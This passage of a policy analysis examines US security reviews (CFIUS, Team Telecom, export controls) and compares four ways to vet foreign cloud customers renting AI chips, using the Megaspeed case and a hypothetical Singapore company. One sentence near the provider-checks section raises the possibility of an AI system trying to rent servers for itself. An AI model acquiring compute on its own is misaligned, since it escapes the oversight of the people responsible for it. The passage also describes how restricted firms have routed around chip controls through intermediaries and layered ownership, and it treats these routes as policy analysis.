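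This doesn't show that a committee would have done better, because Congress didn't create one. Congress set a deadline and decided what would happen if officials did nothing. The FCC might have listed drones anyway, since it later listed routers without such an instruction.

CFIUS does have a statute, and some of its work against Chinese companies continued during the truce. The Justice Department sued Suirui, the Chinese owner of Jupiter Systems, three days before Reuters reported the shelved measures. But that suit enforced an order issued before the truce, which is easier than issuing a new one.

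TikTok is the strongest counterexample, because Trump delayed enforcing Congress's law against it for a year. Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel also shows that a president can reverse the result of a CFIUS case. Any executive-branch committee would work for the president, who could replace its members as easily as the administration replaced the head of the ICTS office.

A statutory committee would therefore probably be better at preventing quiet delays than at resisting a president willing to overrule it openly. How much it helped with delays would depend on what happens when officials do nothing. Under the ICTS rules, a supplier can keep selling until Commerce acts, as Kaspersky did. If a large cloud customer needed approval before it could start, shelving its case would leave it without the chips. That would be unfair to harmless customers caught in an unrelated dispute, so the law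 would also need to set a deadline for a written answer. Officials could still approve a customer as part of a trade negotiation, but one of them would have to sign the approval.

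## What the reviews have done for security

Three measures could show whether the existing reviews improve security: the risky deals they stop, the conditions companies keep, and the attacks and technology transfers they prevent. CFIUS publishes figures on stopped deals and a little on compliance. None of the three review bodies publishes an estimate of the harm it has prevented, and it's hard to see how any of them could.

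### Deals stopped

Presidents issued nine decisions on notices filed from 2016 to 2025, according to CFIUS. All nine were prohibitions, but not all came in time to keep the buyer out.

| Order | Buyer and target | Time from purchase to order |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Grand Chip and Aixtron, a maker of chip equipment | Not yet completed |
| September 2017 | Canyon Bridge and Lattice, a chip designer | Not yet completed |
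| March 2018 | Broadcom and Qualcomm | Not yet completed |
| March 2020 | Beijing Shiji and StayNTouch, a hotel software company | About 18 months |
| August 2020 | ByteDance and Musical.ly | Almost 3 years |
| May 2024 | MineOne and land near a missile base in Wyoming | Almost 2 years |
| January 2025 | Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel | Not yet completed |
| July 2025 | Suirui and Jupiter Systems | About 5 years |
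| January 2026 | HieFo and chip assets from Emcore | About 20 months |

In five of the nine cases, the buyer already owned the business or the land. If it wanted data or technology, it had between 18 months and five years to take them. President Trump later let Nippon Steel's deal go ahead, which leaves only three cases in ten years in which a president blocked a deal before it closed and the block lasted.

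Parties also abandoned seven of the notices filed in 2025 after CFIUS either told them that no conditions would resolve the risk or proposed conditions they refused. They abandoned three more for what CFIUS calls commercial reasons. The seven and the two prohibitions make nine stopped deals out of about 170, or roughly 5 percent.

CFIUS doesn't publish how dangerous those nine were. A buyer may refuse conditions because it plans to steal technology, or because an outside auditor and a separate computer network would cost more than the deal is worth.

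### Conditions kept

CFIUS doesn't publish how many of its 234 active agreements and conditions companies have broken. The number of penalties is a poor measure of violations because, as the Committee notes, many don't lead to a penalty. In 2025, the Committee made two formal findings that companies had failed to submit a mandatory filing, and it is investigating other possible failures that companies reported themselves.

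Even a full count of violations would be an imperfect measure of security. Marlink's 186 unvetted employees all passed when the Justice Department checked them, whereas CFIUS judged that T-Mobile's violations had harmed national security. A company could also keep every promise while its foreign owner learned something valuable in a way the agreement didn't cover.

### Deals nobody proposed

Reviews may protect security mainly by discouraging buyers who expect a refusal. In 2025, 166 of the 347 filings with CFIUS, or 48 percent, involved American companies with critical technology. Only eight of the 38 filings from Chinese investors, or 21 percent, did. One possible reason is that Chinese investors have learned not to pursue such companies.

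There are other explanations, though. American sellers may avoid Chinese buyers for commercial or political reasons, Beijing limits how much money companies can take abroad, and some buyers may not file. Reviews can also deter harmless investors for the same reasons they deter spies, and the statistics don't show this loss.

US intelligence agencies assess every year whether any country or company has a coordinated strategy to buy American critical technology firms. Their findings might help show what the reviews have done for security, but CFIUS says it can't meaningfully summarize them without revealing classified information. The public part of its report warns that foreign governments are "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to get such technology, including hacking. A government that CFIUS stops from buying a company could still get the company's technology by hacking it.

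### Did the 2018 reform change anything?

Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to $29 billion in 2017 and about $5 billion in 2018, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act is an unlikely cause, because Congress passed it in August 2018 and most of its new rules took effect in February 2020, after the drop. China had tightened its own limits on overseas investment in late 2016, and relations between the two countries were getting worse.

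CFIUS was also getting tougher, or facing riskier deals, before the new law. Its figures show that parties withdrew 12 percent of notices during an investigation in 2016 and 30 percent in 2017. The share fell to 13 percent in 2019 and was back at 30 percent in 2022. The law might therefore seem to have made reviews gentler if one compares 2017 with 2019, or tougher if one compares 2019 with 2022.

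A better method is to compare industries that a reform affects with similar ones that it doesn't. *U.S. National Security and De-Globalization* (Godsell, Lel and Miller, 2023) did this for the 2007 reform and found that foreign takeovers of American firms fell in the affected industries relative to the others. Stricter reviews therefore seem to deter buyers, but a count of takeovers doesn't show whether those buyers were dangerous. Applying the method to the 2018 reform is harder because tariffs, new export controls and then the pandemic hit many of the same industries at about the same time.

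*Fencing Off Silicon Valley* by Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2020) comes closer to measuring technology transfer. The economists studied investments by foreign corporations in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015, and found evidence that knowledge flowed from the start-ups to the investors. In their model, the United States can also benefit, because foreign money can pay for technologies that a start-up couldn't otherwise develop. They still conclude that a government may do well to make such investments more expensive. The transfers that CFIUS worries about therefore seem to be real, but the data end before the 2018 reform and can't show whether the reform reduced them.

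### The Chinese carriers

The Chinese state-owned phone companies are the best public record of what happens when officials approve a foreign company and then stop paying attention.

The FCC let American subsidiaries of China Telecom and China Unicom provide international service in the early 2000s. Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet, which belonged to the Chinese state conglomerate CITIC, had similar authorizations. Team Telecom obtained security commitments from China Telecom's subsidiary in 2007 and from Pacific Networks and ComNet in 2009. It never had an agreement with China Unicom's subsidiary, so it had no conditions to monitor.

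*Threats to U.S. Networks*, a bipartisan report published in June 2020 by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that Team Telecom had visited China Telecom's subsidiary and ComNet only twice each since the companies made their commitments. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security had fewer than five employees between them to review new applications and monitor old agreements. Officials had come to see Chinese state ownership as such a serious risk that they opposed China Mobile's application outright, but its competitors were still operating under approvals granted when officials were less wary.

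The FCC then revoked China Telecom's authorizations in October 2021, China Unicom's early in 2022, and those of Pacific Networks and ComNet that March. *Team Telecom's Laser-Sharp Focus on China*, by the American law firm Taft, sets out the reasoning in the last of these cases. The FCC thought Beijing could exploit, influence and control the companies, and could probably force them to comply with its requests without oversight by independent courts. It also pointed to a significant increase in Chinese activity related to network sabotage.

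The case against the Chinese carriers, like Commerce's case against Kaspersky, was mostly about what a foreign government could do. There was some evidence of actual incidents. In 2010, for example, China Telecom's network wrongly advertised itself as a route to a large number of internet addresses for about 18 minutes, which drew some American traffic through China. Engineers also cause such errors by accident, and outsiders couldn't establish that this one was deliberate. If the carriers did spy during their two decades in the American network, the revocations came too late to prevent it.

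The revocations also didn't remove the companies from the country. They covered telecommunications services, but China Telecom kept internet and data center operations that don't need the same authorization. Commerce reportedly planned to ban those operations but shelved the measure in 2026.

The crackdown seems to have begun before the executive order that formalized Team Telecom. President Trump signed the order on April 4, 2020, and the departments recommended revoking China Telecom's authorizations on April 9, so they must have prepared that case under the old informal arrangement. The order added a firmer procedure and a clear power to reopen old licenses. In 2023, the FCC also ordered every holder of an international authorization to report its foreign owners, because the agency's own records were out of date.

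Monitoring improved more slowly. The first enforcement of a Team Telecom agreement was the Marlink settlement of January 2026, nearly six years after the order. National Law Review's *From Bark to Bite* (2026) takes the settlement as a sign that officials now regard such agreements as binding. The evidence is fairly weak, since this is one small settlement in a case that began with the company's own letter.

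### Salt Typhoon

Chinese hackers broke into American telecommunications companies while regulators were removing Chinese carriers from the American network. US officials link the group, which Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, to China's Ministry of State Security. By the end of 2024, the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims, including AT&T and Verizon.

The hackers used stolen credentials and known flaws in network equipment that the companies hadn't fixed. In one case, according to a White House official, a single administrator's account gave access to more than 100,000 routers. The hackers collected call records, listened to some political figures' calls, and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

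An ownership review would have found no problem at AT&T or Verizon, because both are American companies and the weakness was in their security practices. Without owning either company, China got much of what officials had feared it would get through China Telecom.

The revocations still make spying harder for Beijing, because a carrier it controls could help its spies in ways that are harder to detect than a break-in. One case also mildly supports oversight. T-Mobile, which has a foreign parent and a CFIUS mitigation agreement, said in November 2024 that it had stopped similar attackers before they reached sensitive customer data. The agreement may have had nothing to do with it, though, and the only account is the company's own.

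Cloud computing has the same gap. A hacker who steals an American company's password can run jobs on its account. The provider will see an American customer, so a committee that vets foreign customers would never hear of the case.

### Restricted companies that rented chips

Journalists have documented several ways in which Chinese companies and universities got computing power from chips that they couldn't buy:

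- iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company on Commerce's Entity List, rented time on Nvidia A100s, the Financial Times reported in March 2023.
- Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s, which it bought through a Chinese intermediary. Reuters found this in public tender documents in August 2024, along with similar requests from other Chinese institutions.
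- INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data center in Jakarta that belonged to an Indonesian telecom company, according to a Wall Street Journal report of November 2025. That is about seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.
- Engineers from another Chinese company flew to Malaysia in early 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, the same newspaper reported. They trained models on about 300 rented servers and took the results home. The company had first rented through a Singapore subsidiary, then through a Malaysian company with local directors.

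Most of this was probably legal at the time. Nobody had the job of reviewing the customers, so these cases aren't failures of an existing review.

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. That would raise its total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent in 2026. It is also nearly three times what $12.58 billion would buy over three years at $2 an hour per chip. If the reports are right, the November rule has disrupted only part of the business, or there are more large Chinese customers than the earlier estimate of 63.

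### What investigators have established about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is by far the biggest case and has the most investigators. According to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks, the company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware up to 2025. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of a server, that would be about 115,000 chips, or 150 times the November threshold.

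One suspicion is that Megaspeed kept these chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to customers in China, which was generally lawful before November 2026. The other is that some of the chips themselves went to China, which would have required a license.

A New York Times investigation, reported by Cherney for Reuters, found that Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve Chinese customers remotely. American officials also noticed that the company had imported more chips than its known data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. This mismatch is a reason to count the chips but doesn't prove smuggling, since some could be in storage or at an undisclosed site.

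Governments have confirmed less than the press has reported:

- **United States.** Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirms that Justice now leads a criminal investigation. It doesn't announce any charges against the company or describe what the inspectors found.
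- **Singapore.** Police have been investigating since February 2025 whether servers declared for Malaysia went on to another destination. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that they found insufficient evidence of false declarations by the former chief executive, but are still investigating the company and six other people.
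- **Malaysia.** The trade ministry is checking whether anyone improperly re-exported the chips. It also denies having ever cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, as Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, reports.

Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In December 2025, it claimed that reviews by Commerce, the Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The Malaysian ministry's denial undercuts that claim. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) notes that the company has since hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips.

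Commerce's blacklisting of Megaspeed doesn't settle the question either. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any occurred. Days later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. That link alone doesn't show that the chips came from Megaspeed.

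The public evidence for remote use by Chinese customers is reasonably good, while smuggling remains unproven. That isn't much after more than two years and investigations by at least three governments, partly because the investigators didn't share what they had. Singapore learned that the Americans were interested in Megaspeed only on the day of the June 2025 inspection, four months into its own case. It then asked repeatedly for help getting records from Supermicro, the American company that supplied servers, and says it received little.

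Cutting off supply was difficult too. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that imports continued. The Entity List now restricts new supplies, but it doesn't take away the chips the company already has.

### Which cases a check of owners would have caught

| Case | What the owners reveal | What only a check of use reveals |
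|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | A company already on the Entity List | What it trained |
| Shenzhen University | An intermediary, not the university | Who was behind the account |
| INF Tech | A headquarters in Shanghai | What it trained |
| The Malaysian company | Local directors | Engineers from China, and models leaving the country |
| Megaspeed | Past Chinese links and unclear ultimate owners | Where the chips are, and who rents them |

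A simple ownership check would have identified iFlytek and INF Tech if someone had been required to run it. It would probably have missed Shenzhen University and the company with the suitcases, because the contracts were in someone else's name. A more thorough search might have traced the Malaysian company to its Chinese backers, but a determined customer can add layers of ownership faster than an investigator can trace them.

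An ownership review would at least have raised questions about Megaspeed. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator from Arkansas, described it to Commerce as a spin-off of 7Road, which he called a Chinese government-owned cloud company. Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace links to past Chinese state investment. These records existed when Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner, four days after the company was created. But a history of Chinese investment doesn't show who was using the chips in 2025. To find that out, officials would have needed customer contracts, login records and a count of the chips in each building.

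Neither kind of check on cloud customers would stop ordinary smuggling, which doesn't involve renting. In March 2026, for example, prosecutors charged a cofounder of Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, as Fortune (2026) reports. He has pleaded not guilty. Stricter vetting of cloud customers could make smuggling more attractive to companies that can no longer rent.

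IAPS warns that the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only IaaS. The bureau would still lack clear authority if a restricted company trained the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software.

A committee on cloud customers could measure its results better than CFIUS does, because the provider's logs record what each customer did. The simplest way would be to inspect some approved customers at random, in addition to the suspicious ones. Suppose inspectors picked 50 of the estimated 250 large customers and found no hidden users. If 6 percent of all customers had hidden users, the chance of missing every one of them would be at most:

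0.94^50 ≈ 0.045

The committee could therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true share was below 6 percent, if its inspectors could recognize a hidden user. Fifty inspections is ten more than CFIUS's monitoring agencies made in 2025. Repeating them every year would show whether compliance was improving or worsening, which nobody can tell from CFIUS's published figures.

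## Four ways to share the vetting of cloud customers, tested on one case

Before inspectors can check on approved customers, someone has to approve them. Agencies could share that decision in at least four ways:

- A joint committee could review each large foreign customer.
- Commerce could license the customers after consulting other departments.
- Cloud providers could check everyone and refer only the hard cases to a joint panel.
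- Officials could approve customers, or whole data centers, in advance.

All four approaches would probably let a Norwegian weather service through and stop a Chinese weapons laboratory that applied under its own name. They differ more on customers between these extremes.

### The customer

The test case is an invented company with headquarters in Singapore that wants to rent 4,000 H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips, from an American provider for six months. The chips are in Virginia. A Shanghai investment fund with many small investors owns 30 percent of the company and appoints one director. The founders and other Singaporeans own the rest. The company plans to train a customer service model for Southeast Asian languages. After two months, it asks for another 4,000 chips for the rest of the contract.

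The two orders have a total processing performance (TPP) of:

- First order: 4,000 × 15,832 = 63,328,000
- After doubling: 8,000 × 15,832 = 126,656,000

The first order is about five times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access. The doubled order is half of the 253,000,000 TPP used earlier as a threshold for frontier training. At $2 per chip-hour, the contract is initially worth $35 million and grows to $59 million.

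The company would use about 29 million chip-hours in all, roughly ten times what DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model. At 40 percent of peak speed, that is about 4 × 10^25 operations. This is less than half the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's AI order, so even the 2024 proposal might not have required the provider to report the training.

No official has to approve this rental today, because the chips stay in the United States and the company has neither its headquarters nor a parent company in China. The Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own, with a threshold of 50 percent ownership, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). It wouldn't cover the company even if the Shanghai fund were on the Entity List. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion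 of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has suspended the rule until January 10, 2027.

Reviewers would have to work out whether the Chinese stake is an ordinary investment or the fund expects a copy of the model.

### A committee for large foreign customers

There appears to be no developed public proposal to vet cloud customers through a committee like CFIUS or Team Telecom. The most detailed plan for customer checks, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, would give the work to Commerce. The committee described here is therefore hypothetical, and combines CFIUS's filings and power to set conditions with Team Telecom's majority vote.

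Congress would have to pass a new law, because renting a server isn't an investment, so CFIUS has no power over it. The President could create a committee by executive order, as with Team Telecom, but the committee would have no license to attach its advice to. The law would need to require approval before a large rental starts, allow penalties, and keep filings confidential.

Without a bill, it's hard to say who would support this. Lawmakers who want Defense and State to have more say over chip exports might like it. Commerce would probably object to losing power, and providers to losing time. *CFIUS and America First Investment* (Heifetz and Grotto, 2025) calls CFIUS "ripe for reform", which is a reason not to copy all of its procedures.

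The committee would see the Singapore company only if it reviewed every foreign customer above 12,000,000 TPP, which would take an estimated 110 staff. A smaller committee that looked only at frontier clusters, or only at customers with headquarters or a parent company in China, would miss the company both before and after it doubled its order.

If the company did have to file, it would describe its owners, directors and training plans. At CFIUS's pace in 2025, it would get an answer after 72 days if the case closed in the first review, or after 117 days if it went to an investigation. The Chinese stake makes an investigation fairly likely. Withdrawing and refiling could add another three months.

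All the member agencies would see the file, and the intelligence agencies would assess the fund. None of them would normally see the company's training data or its model.

The main advantage of a committee is the range of conditions it could set. Besides requiring logs, a shutoff and a ceiling on chips, it could address the ownership directly. The company might have to promise to keep the fund's director away from technical information and not to give the fund a copy of the model. A provider couldn't check either promise from its logs, so the committee would need an auditor inside the company.

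The second order would be a problem. If the company files again on day 61 and the paperwork takes as long as before, the committee clears the extra chips on day 133 of a 183-day contract. If it investigates, it clears them on day 178, and the company has them for only five days.

The company could avoid this by asking for 8,000 chips at the start. But if every customer did that, the committee would spend much of its time reviewing orders that nobody placed, and the ceilings it approved would be too high to be much use as warnings.

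### Commerce licenses with referral to other departments

Commerce already has a vetting process with deadlines, expert staff and a route for appeals, but it lacks clear authority over a customer who uses chips in Virginia from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce that authority.

Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave the bill a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. An earlier version stalled in the Senate after September 2024, but the current bill has sponsors from both parties there. Licensing also has support among lawmakers who want tighter controls on China. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as an important step in keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands".

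The bill might still not cover the Singapore company. The Senate version applies to a "foreign person of concern". According to IAPS, this means a government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, an entity located or headquartered in one of those countries, or a person subject to its jurisdiction. Hong Kong and Macau count too. A Singapore company with a minority Chinese shareholder doesn't meet this definition, although engineers who logged in from an office in Shenzhen might.

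The House version is broader. Under the definition Freshfields describes, any foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location has remote access to it. The bureau could then require a license for the Singapore company, but it would have to write a rule requiring one. If it reused the headquarters test from November, the company could rent its 4,000 chips without applying to anyone.

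The House version's breadth also gives AI companies a reason to worry. IAPS says it appears to cover software as a service, which could let the bureau control foreigners' access to AI models as well as chips. Commerce has already tried something similar under other legal powers, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and Anthropic shut off access to them. IAPS doesn't think this is a reason to leave software out of the bill, but it wants Congress to set careful limits.

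Suppose the bureau required a license for any large foreign customer with at least 25 percent Chinese ownership. The provider would apply for the license, as exporters do now, so the company would have to show the provider its ownership records and plans. The departments of State, Defense and Energy would also see them. If the departments disagreed, Commerce's chair would make the first decision.

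The license would take 62 days at the 2025 average. At the median that exporters to China reported, it would take 210 days, which is longer than the six-month project.

The license's conditions would bind the provider, so a ceiling or a logging requirement would be easy to enforce. A license is less suited to conditions about the Shanghai fund, because the provider has no control over the company's board.

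A license normally covers a stated quantity, so doubling the order would mean another application. If that application took the average time, the company would have its extra chips for only the last 60 days of the contract. The bureau could shorten the wait by licensing a range, such as 4,000 chips now and up to 8,000 if the owners and the project stay the same.

### Provider checks with a panel for hard cases

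Most published proposals are closest to this design. The 2023 plan for provider checks would have the government write profiles of high-risk customers. Providers would verify identities, look for fraud, keep records and report customers who match a profile. Officials could then require a provider to refuse a customer. That plan gives the government's side of the work to Commerce, and this design adds the joint panel.

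Semafor's *White House Could Force Cloud Companies to Disclose AI Customers* names OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, as advocates of customer checks for computing power. Brad Smith of Microsoft has also called for them. But support for checks in general doesn't imply support for a government panel that can refuse a paying customer.

Commerce could create the identity checks without Congress by finishing the rule it proposed in 2024. Giving the panel binding authority would be harder. The special measures in that proposal are for cyberattacks, so Commerce couldn't use them against a company it suspects of sharing a model with a Chinese investor. Until Congress passed something like the Remote Access Security Act, the panel could only advise the provider, which is free to turn down the customer.

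The definition of a hard case matters. The 2024 proposal's 25 percent test for individual owners might identify no Chinese owner, because the Shanghai fund's own investors all hold small stakes. Team Telecom's 10 percent test would identify the fund itself.

A provider also shouldn't have much discretion over what to refer, because it stands to lose a $35 million contract. Fixed rules would be safer. For example, a provider might have to refer any order above 12,000,000 TPP when:

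- an investor from a country under a US arms embargo owns at least 10 percent of the customer
- the provider can't establish who ultimately owns the customer
- the customer plans to resell the computing or let other companies use it

The Singapore company meets the first of these conditions. The provider's own check might take three days. A panel given the same 30 days that departments get for license referrals would answer about a month later. In the meantime, the company could start with 757 chips, just under the threshold. That is less than a fifth of what it wants but enough to test its software.

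The provider would keep most of the company's records, and only the referred file would go to the panel. The government would never have a file on companies that no rule singled out. This is the least intrusive of the four designs for ordinary customers, and it also covers accounts too small to justify a committee's review, including those of most hackers. A check for a real legal entity might stop an AI system that tries to rent servers for itself, a possibility the 2023 plan mentions.

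When the company doubles its order, the provider sees the request at once and can check whether the owners have changed. If the panel has to do another review, the company gets the extra chips only for the last 89 days. If the panel cleared the company for up to 8,000 chips the first time, the company doesn't have to wait.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on what the provider notices and passes on. If the Shanghai fund had held its stake through three Singapore companies with 10 percent each, a hurried provider might have seen three local investors. Random audits and penalties for providers that fail to refer obvious cases would help.

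### Approval in advance

Since 2007, Commerce has approved some foreign companies in advance through its Validated End-User program, so shipments to them don't each need a separate license. The program originally served companies such as chip manufacturers, first in China and later in India.

In October 2024, Commerce added a version for data centers, in a rule it published in the Federal Register. A data center outside the embargoed countries could apply to receive AI chips, and its application had to include:

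- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it from giving one
- any business with companies on US blacklists
- its physical security, and its rules on which employees could reach the machines
- plans for logging and monitoring, and for how much computing each use would need

The data center's own government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be used safely, so a company with excellent security could still fail if its government didn't want to negotiate.

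The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, makes the decisions. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members are State, Defense, Energy and sometimes other agencies. It has 30 days to decide after all the members have the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers. Approval requires a unanimous vote, while removal requires only a majority. Both rules favor caution, although a department that loses a vote can appeal to the same higher committees that settle license disputes.

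An approval came with conditions, which might require the data center to keep out people who worked for companies or countries of concern, limit how much computing it sold to them, and let US officials inspect the site. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* adds that approved data centers had to report twice a year on their stock of chips and on how each customer was using them. No other existing arrangement described so far would have given several departments such regular information about cloud customers.

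The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 soon split the program into "universal" approvals, for companies from the United States and close allies that wanted to build in many countries, and "national" approvals, for a single country. The rule also added caps on computing. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the rule's complexity and called parts of it impractical (SIA (2025)). Commerce never enforced the rule, but the program's guidelines stayed in the regulations, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still listed them in August 2026.

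The data center version now appears to be gone. Gayed (2026) reports in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that the November rule removed its framework from the regulations. Gayed also describes the change as the end of the program's caps, which leaves some doubt about whether any of the simpler 2024 version survives. The older program for other companies is also shrinking. Commerce removed three Chinese facilities from it at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*.

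The November rule exempts companies with American headquarters. This is a much cruder way to trust companies in advance, because no committee decides which of these companies deserve that trust.

Commerce could probably revive the program for data centers abroad by regulation, which is how it set up the original. To cover the Singapore company's rental in Virginia, where there is no export to authorize, Commerce would need the Remote Access Security Act or another new law.

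If the chips were in an approved data center in Malaysia instead, the company could start at once. The data center's operator would judge whether a 30 percent Chinese stake made the company a customer of concern. U.S. officials would read about the company in the next half-yearly report, which might not arrive until the company's six-month contract was ending. The order could double without officials knowing, unless the approval required earlier notice of large changes.

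Approving the customer itself would work better here. The committee would take 30 days, plus the time the company spent answering questions, and might approve up to 8,000 chips for a year. The second order would then go through in minutes. But if the fund's director were a Chinese citizen, the company would probably fail to qualify under rules as strict as those drafted for CFIUS's Known Investor Program. Since approval needs a unanimous vote, a single department with doubts could also block the company at the first stage.

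### How the four designs compare

| | Customer committee | Commerce licenses | Provider checks and panel | Advance approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 72 to 117 days, more after a refiling | 62 days on average; sometimes over 180 | About 3 days, or 33 with a referral | 30 days or more at first, then minutes |
| Consistency | One body decides, but outsiders can't compare cases | One process, with Commerce's chair deciding most disputes | Good with fixed referral rules, poor if providers use their own judgment | One vote covers many orders, but data centers interpret the conditions |
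| Mitigation agreements | Can bind the customer, its owners and the provider | Mainly bind the provider | Standard limits for most, special terms after a referral | Ceiling, expiry date and inspections |
| Security results | Looks closely at every large customer, but misses small ones | Misses this company if the headquarters test stays | Covers every account, but depends on providers | Good records of use, which may arrive late |

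The day counts for licenses and for the committee are based on how long the existing bodies took in 2025. The counts for the panel and for advance approval are mostly official deadlines, which agencies often miss, so the real differences in speed would be smaller.

A mixture of arrangements would probably work best for this customer. Provider checks with fixed referral rules would find the Shanghai fund within days, and a panel that approved a ceiling of 8,000 chips would avoid a second review. The panel should also be able to set conditions on what the fund may receive, which neither a provider nor a standard license could do well. A full committee would set those conditions best, but its review would take up much of the project's schedule for a company that may well be harmless.

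The choice of ownership test matters about as much as the choice of design. Under the November rule's headquarters test, the four designs would alert officials to this company before it started work only if a committee or panel reviewed all large foreign customers, regardless of country.

### Providers' objections: cost

Cloud companies have to pay for the checks the government requires. Fortune (2024) noted that under the 2024 proposal Amazon and its competitors would have to budget for collecting foreign customers' details. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, add that providers would need new procedures to learn how customers train and test their models.

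The paperwork itself is cheap relative to a large order. A full review of 400 hours would cost the government about $44,000, assuming each official costs $200,000 a year. Even if the provider and customer spent several times that on lawyers, the total would be a small part of a $35 million contract.

Waiting costs far more: if the provider keeps 4,000 chips idle for the Singapore company, it loses $192,000 a day, or $13.8 million over a 72-day review. The objection is therefore strong against a slow committee but fairly weak against a three-day check. The objection is also stronger for small accounts, where 20 minutes of a manager's time may cost more than the customer spends in a month. Automated identity checks are the obvious answer for those accounts, though they will catch only careless impostors.

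Allison and Triolo give officials another reply, which is that the reporting rules for large models would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies. That was true of the 10^26 threshold, but it's less true at 12,000,000 TPP, where there may be 250 customers.

### Confidentiality

Some of the information reviewers want is commercially sensitive. Under the 2024 proposal, as Allison and Triolo describe it, a provider would have had to report when a foreign customer's training run would start and finish, how much computing power it would use, and whether the customer had suffered security breaches. Customers would also have had to share how they tested their models for dangerous behavior.

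As the 2023 plan argues in response, a ceiling on chips avoids the problem because providers already measure use. The problem remains for questions about what a model is for or who will get it, and those questions matter most for the Singapore company.

The company may also have more to fear from its provider than from the government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, and a start-up won't want to hand its training plans to a competitor. A cloud panel could take the customer's answers directly, as Team Telecom does. The provider would learn only that officials had cleared the customer and what limits to apply.

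That would still leave foreign governments unhappy. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans could put privacy and trade secrets at risk and "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Many Europeans also remember the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. A promise of confidentiality from several US agencies may not reassure a company that is worried about those same agencies.

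### Customers moving to foreign clouds

Providers' most serious objection is that customers will go elsewhere. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two thirds of a $180 billion world market for rented servers and storage, according to Allison and Triolo, while Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei competed with them in some countries. The 2023 plan opposes a complete ban on Chinese customers partly because American companies could lose market share while China built up its own computing or found it somewhere else.

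Most foreign clouds also need American chips, so export controls can cover some customers who rent abroad. A Chinese company, for example, would also come under the November rule at a large data center in Malaysia. But the controls wouldn't cover the Singapore company. If Congress created a review only for chips in the United States, the company could rent 4,000 H100s from a Japanese provider in Osaka instead, and no American official would review the rental. The provider in Virginia would lose the contract, and the government would lose access to the records.

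Commerce could close this gap by adding the same customer checks to its licenses for chips abroad, as it did with some licenses in January 2026. But it can do that only where a chip needs a license, and the November rule dropped the worldwide requirement. Extending the checks to Osaka would mean either restoring that requirement, which allies disliked, or persuading Japan to run its own checks.

Allison and Triolo prefer the second route. In their proposal, AI developers would report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. American cloud companies would confirm only that a customer had reported. The Singapore company would then deal mainly with Singapore's government, which knows local corporate records better than Washington does and can send inspectors to the company's office.

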